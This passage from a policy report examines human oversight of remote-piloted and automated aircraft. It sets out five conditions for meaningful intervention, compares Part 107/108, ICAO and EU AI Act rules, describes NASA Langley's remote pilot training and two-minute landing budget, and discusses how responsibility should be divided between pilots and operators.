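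Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This duty may not carry over into aviation rules, because it is in a different section of the Act from the requirements the Commission must take into account. Aviation already has its own licences and training rules, but they have to cover what Article 26 would otherwise have required.

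### Five conditions for real oversight

Gaube and colleagues argue that a person can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have the control to carry it out. Applied to aircraft, this gives five conditions, and earlier cases show what happens when each is missing:

- Information: Watchkeeper WK031's landing system told its crew that the aircraft had landed while it was diving towards the ground.
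- Time: If the camera finds the truck half a nautical mile out, the remote pilot has 2.5 seconds to answer.
- Competence: The pilot at Nogales had 27 hours on the Predator B and had missed the training on handing over control.
- Authority: In the patent application for a remote copilot, the pilot on board can shut the copilot out.
- A working means to intervene: Once the Predator B had dropped out of radio range, no command could reach it.

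All five conditions must hold at once. If each held independently in 95 per cent of emergencies, all five would hold in only 77 per cent (0.95⁵). The table compares the main rules and proposals with them.

| Rule | Information | Time | Competence | Authority | Means to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 107, in force | Crew must see the drone | No figure | Certificate and written test | Final say over the flight | Must be able to direct the drone |
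| Part 108, proposed | Adequate communications coverage | No figure in the fact sheet | Training by the operator, no certificate | May intervene to keep the flight safe | High-level commands |
| Section 927, in use | Case by case | Case by case | Training programme in the application | Case by case | Case by case |
| ICAO link standards | Alerts about the link, time stamps | Decision time for a lost link | Separate licence standards | Aircraft can confirm the station is authorised | Link good enough for the airspace |
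| EU definition of a remote pilot, in force | Monitors the course | "At any time" | Separate rules | Responsible for the flight | Able to change course |
| AI Act, Article 14, indirect | Must understand the output and its limits | No figure | Separate article | May override the output | Safe stop |

The rules are weakest on how much time the remote pilot needs to act. A pilot can have the alert, training and override button that a rule requires and still be unable to act before the aircraft hits something. RTCA's detect-and-avoid standard partly fills this gap with alert times for traffic. There is no comparable published figure for a truck on the runway or a failing engine, and the cockpit alerting rule doesn't specify a time in seconds either.

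NASA's Langley Research Center has shown how an operator can write a time limit into its own rules. For small drones flying beyond visual range, its safety case requires that the aircraft can always land within two minutes. Revesz, Unverricht and colleagues, in *Advancements in Remote Ground Control Station Operator Pilot in Command Training Program*, give the calculation:

| Part of the two minutes | Time |
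|---|---|
| Buffer | 30 s |
| Cruise to the landing place at 30 knots | 43 s |
| Fast descent | 22 s |
| Slow descent | 25 s |

At 30 knots the drone covers about 2,200 feet in 43 seconds, so it must always have a landing place within that distance. The operator presumably has to notice the problem and decide what to do within the 30-second buffer. NASA's traffic display covers five nautical miles around the test range. An aircraft that enters this area at more than 150 knots could reach the range in less than two minutes, before the drone has landed. NASA therefore also trains operators to send the drone down to 200 feet as soon as an aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position appears.

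A regulator could require a similar calculation for every alert that needs a human response. The manufacturer would state the time available, subtract the delays in both directions, and show that, say, 95 per cent of trained pilots can respond in the time left. If fewer can, the aircraft would have to act by itself. In the truck example, a pilot would probably pass this test with 42.5 seconds to respond but would fail with 2.5 seconds.

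### How NASA trained its remote pilots

It is easier to write a rule about competence than about time, but the training also has to match the job. Until 2023, NASA Langley's small drones flew with a safety pilot in the field, who was pilot in command and could take over from an operator in the remote control room. For flights beyond visual range, the remote operator had to become pilot in command, and NASA had no training for this.

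NASA already had two lower qualifications, one for basic operators, who worked with the drone in sight, and one for remote operators, who worked from the control room while the safety pilot watched the drone. Its new course required both, along with a medical examination and earlier training in crew coordination, airspace limits and batteries, and only five people qualified to take it.

The trainees had three four-hour simulator sessions before they flew real drones. They practised nine emergencies, which included:

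- GPS fails and the drone starts to descend, drifting with the wind. The trainee has to find its position by other means and decide whether to let it land or cut the motors and let it fall.
- The main link fails. After 15 seconds the trainee has to switch to a tablet with a mobile connection and order the drone to return.
- A light aircraft appears on the traffic display but not on the main control screen.
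- The drone has to avoid traffic close to the boundary of its permitted area, and the trainee decides whether to let the automation continue.
- Both links fail and another aircraft approaches. The trainee can only track the drone on the traffic display and tell the others where it is.

All five trainees passed, and none had to repeat an emergency more than once. Each then flew three or four live flights as pilot in command. This shows that NASA could prepare experienced operators in a few days, but it is weak evidence of how well they would cope with a real emergency. The instructors used their own judgement to decide who passed, and NASA had no control group. Revesz and colleagues recommend objective measures and a comparison with people who have not taken the course.

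The instructors' observations may be more useful than the pass rate because they describe problems that a written test might miss. Trainees who flew frequently tended to rush and sometimes skipped steps, as the pilot did at Nogales. When the instructors made them explain each step aloud, some showed a shallow or mistaken understanding of the system. Less experienced trainees responded late and said little to the rest of the crew.

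Trainees also forgot some of the material when two or three weeks passed between sessions. NASA requires its qualified remote pilots to have flown or trained within the past 90 days. That may be enough for routine flying, but a pilot who has practised an emergency procedure once in a simulator could forget it much sooner.

NASA's remote pilots also had help from a colleague who watched the radar, another who monitored the traffic display, and a range safety officer who oversaw the whole flight. None of the nine emergencies involved a second drone under the same pilot's command. A flight coordinator overseeing several delivery drones without such a team would need different training, which the drone company would be responsible for providing under the Part 108 proposal.

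### Who should answer for the flight

Some pilots and operators want a named, qualified person to be responsible for every flight. Pilots can then refuse a flight they think is unsafe, and their certificates give them professional standing independent of their employer. After an accident, the company cannot cite a procedure that no particular person was responsible for following.

A counter-proposal in DroneXL's *FAA Forgot Drone Pilot in Part 108* (2025) would require low-risk flights to have a certificated remote pilot in command who is always in the loop, either flying by hand or supervising a simple preset route. It would keep most of Part 108 for highly automated drones, so the disagreement with the FAA is partly about which flights still need a traditional pilot.

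The Part 108 proposal puts the main responsibility on the company. Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* describes this as a move from individual certification to organisational accountability. The argument for this is that the company decides how many drones each coordinator watches, how long shifts last and what training people get. The manufacturer decides what information the alerts contain and which commands are available, and the coordinator can't change any of this in the seconds after an alert.

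Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation. In NASA's double link failure, for example, the remote pilot remains in command even though the drone cannot receive commands, and could easily be blamed if it hit something.

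The case against naming a responsible person is strong for emergencies like this one, but weaker when there is time to decide. It is fair to hold the pilot at Nogales responsible for not using his checklist, but not for the lever's two functions or the missing part of his training. Responsibility could be divided the same way elsewhere. The person on the ground would answer for decisions made when all five conditions were met, and the operator or manufacturer would answer for any condition that was not. A flight coordinator could also have a protected right to refuse a flight without becoming responsible for everything that happens on it.

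This division would be hard to apply without good records. A company could claim that its coordinator had 25 seconds to respond even if the alert arrived 20 seconds late. Under the Part 108 proposal, operators would record the flight path and the names of the staff assigned to each flight. The FAA's fact sheet does not mention recording when an alert reached the screen or when the person answered it. With only those records, an investigator could find out who was on duty but might not be able to tell whether that person had a chance to intervene.
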